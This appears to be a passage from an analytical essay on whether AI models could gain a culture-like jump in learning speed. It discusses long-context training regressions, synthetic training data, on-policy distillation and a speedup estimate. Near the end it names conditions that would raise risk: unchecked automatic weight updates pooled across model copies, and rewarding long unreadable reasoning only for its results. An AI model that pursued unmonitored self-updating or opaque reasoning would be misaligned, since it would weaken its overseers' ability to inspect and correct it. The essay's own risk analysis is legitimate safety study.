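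Changing a model's weights can damage abilities it already has. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that after Nvidia trained the Super model on contexts of up to 256,000 tokens, its score on a test of million-token contexts fell from 79.9 to 33.5. Another 9 billion tokens of long-context training raised it to 81.0. The repair took only about a quarter as many tokens as the original long-context phase, but it depended on engineers who noticed the damage and had suitable data. A model that updated its weights continuously for millions of users would need some way to detect and repair such losses as it went.

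Training on model-written text is already part of how developers build models, and some of the gains are substantial. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports tests of several generated datasets. For one of them, a Qwen model from another company turned statements from Wikipedia articles into questions. Nvidia added these during the last 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, rose from 40.2 to 50.2 percent. Another dataset contained new questions modelled on the training portions of public benchmarks:

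| Benchmark | Without generated questions | With generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 64.8 | 66.6 |
| Programming average | 73.2 | 75.1 |
| Mathematics average | 87.6 | 87.9 |

These gains are good evidence that generated text can help a model use knowledge that people have already written down, but weak evidence for the unlimited self-improvement that the first commenter had in mind. The facts in the first dataset came from Wikipedia. The questions in the second resembled the tests, although Nvidia didn't use the test questions themselves, so some of the improvement probably comes from practice with the format.

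A method called on-policy distillation comes closer to combining what separate learners have found out. The student model writes its own answer, and at each token a teacher model shows how likely it would have made each possible next token. In its usual form, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right],$$

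where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_T$ is the teacher, $x$ is the student's text and KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of its own attempts, including situations that result from its own mistakes.

Nvidia trained more than ten specialist teachers and used this method to combine their skills in Nemotron 3 Ultra. For V4, DeepSeek used it to completely replace the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning. But the specialists learned by changing their weights during development, so the whole process is outer training.

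With a small change, the method could preserve what a model learns in context. The teacher would be a model with a useful context, and the student would be the same model without it. Training would then push the student to behave as if it had read that context, which is what the second commenter meant by distillation. The result would depend on how well the teacher had learned from the context, and the student would also learn the teacher's errors. Someone also has to choose which contexts are worth keeping, and that choice is hard to automate for work that has no quick and reliable test.

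### What would resemble the human case

Pope's estimate for human culture can be adapted to these methods. Let $u$ be the amount learned in use between one model and the next, divided by the amount learned in training, and let $r$ be the fraction that the next model keeps. Progress per generation then speeds up by a factor of roughly

$$1 + ur.$$

With Pope's figures for humans, this comes to about 126,000. If V4-Pro learns as much from a token in use as from one in training, users would have to fill 33 million contexts of a million tokens each for $u$ to reach 1. Even with ten times that much use and perfect retention, progress would be only 11 times faster.

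The assumption about tokens could be wrong in either direction. Many users ask for similar things, so much of what models learn from them is repetitive, but the result of a new experiment can be worth far more than another page of familiar text. With $u$ at 10 in tokens and perfect retention, the average token in use would have to be worth more than 12,000 training tokens to match Pope's figure for culture. That seems very unlikely. An elevenfold speedup would still transform AI research, and it could be dangerous without matching the human jump.

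AI would come closer to the human case if far more optimization happened in use than in training, models kept almost none of what they learned in use, and someone then found an efficient way to keep most of the useful part. Models would then start to accumulate learning that had previously been lost, as humans did through culture. Automatic weight updates that merged the experience of many copies would have a similar effect, particularly if nobody checked the updates first. Rewarding long runs of unreadable reasoning only for their results would bring AI closer to Pope's third condition.

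Longer context windows wouldn't do this by themselves. A billion-token window would give one learner about as many steps as a brain gets in 20 years, but the learning would still disappear with the context. Training would also still supply far more optimization than evolution does in a generation. A memory file that helps one agent with one project wouldn't change much either, because no other copy of the model benefits. Starting each model from its predecessor's weights makes a sudden release less likely, because less learning goes to waste.
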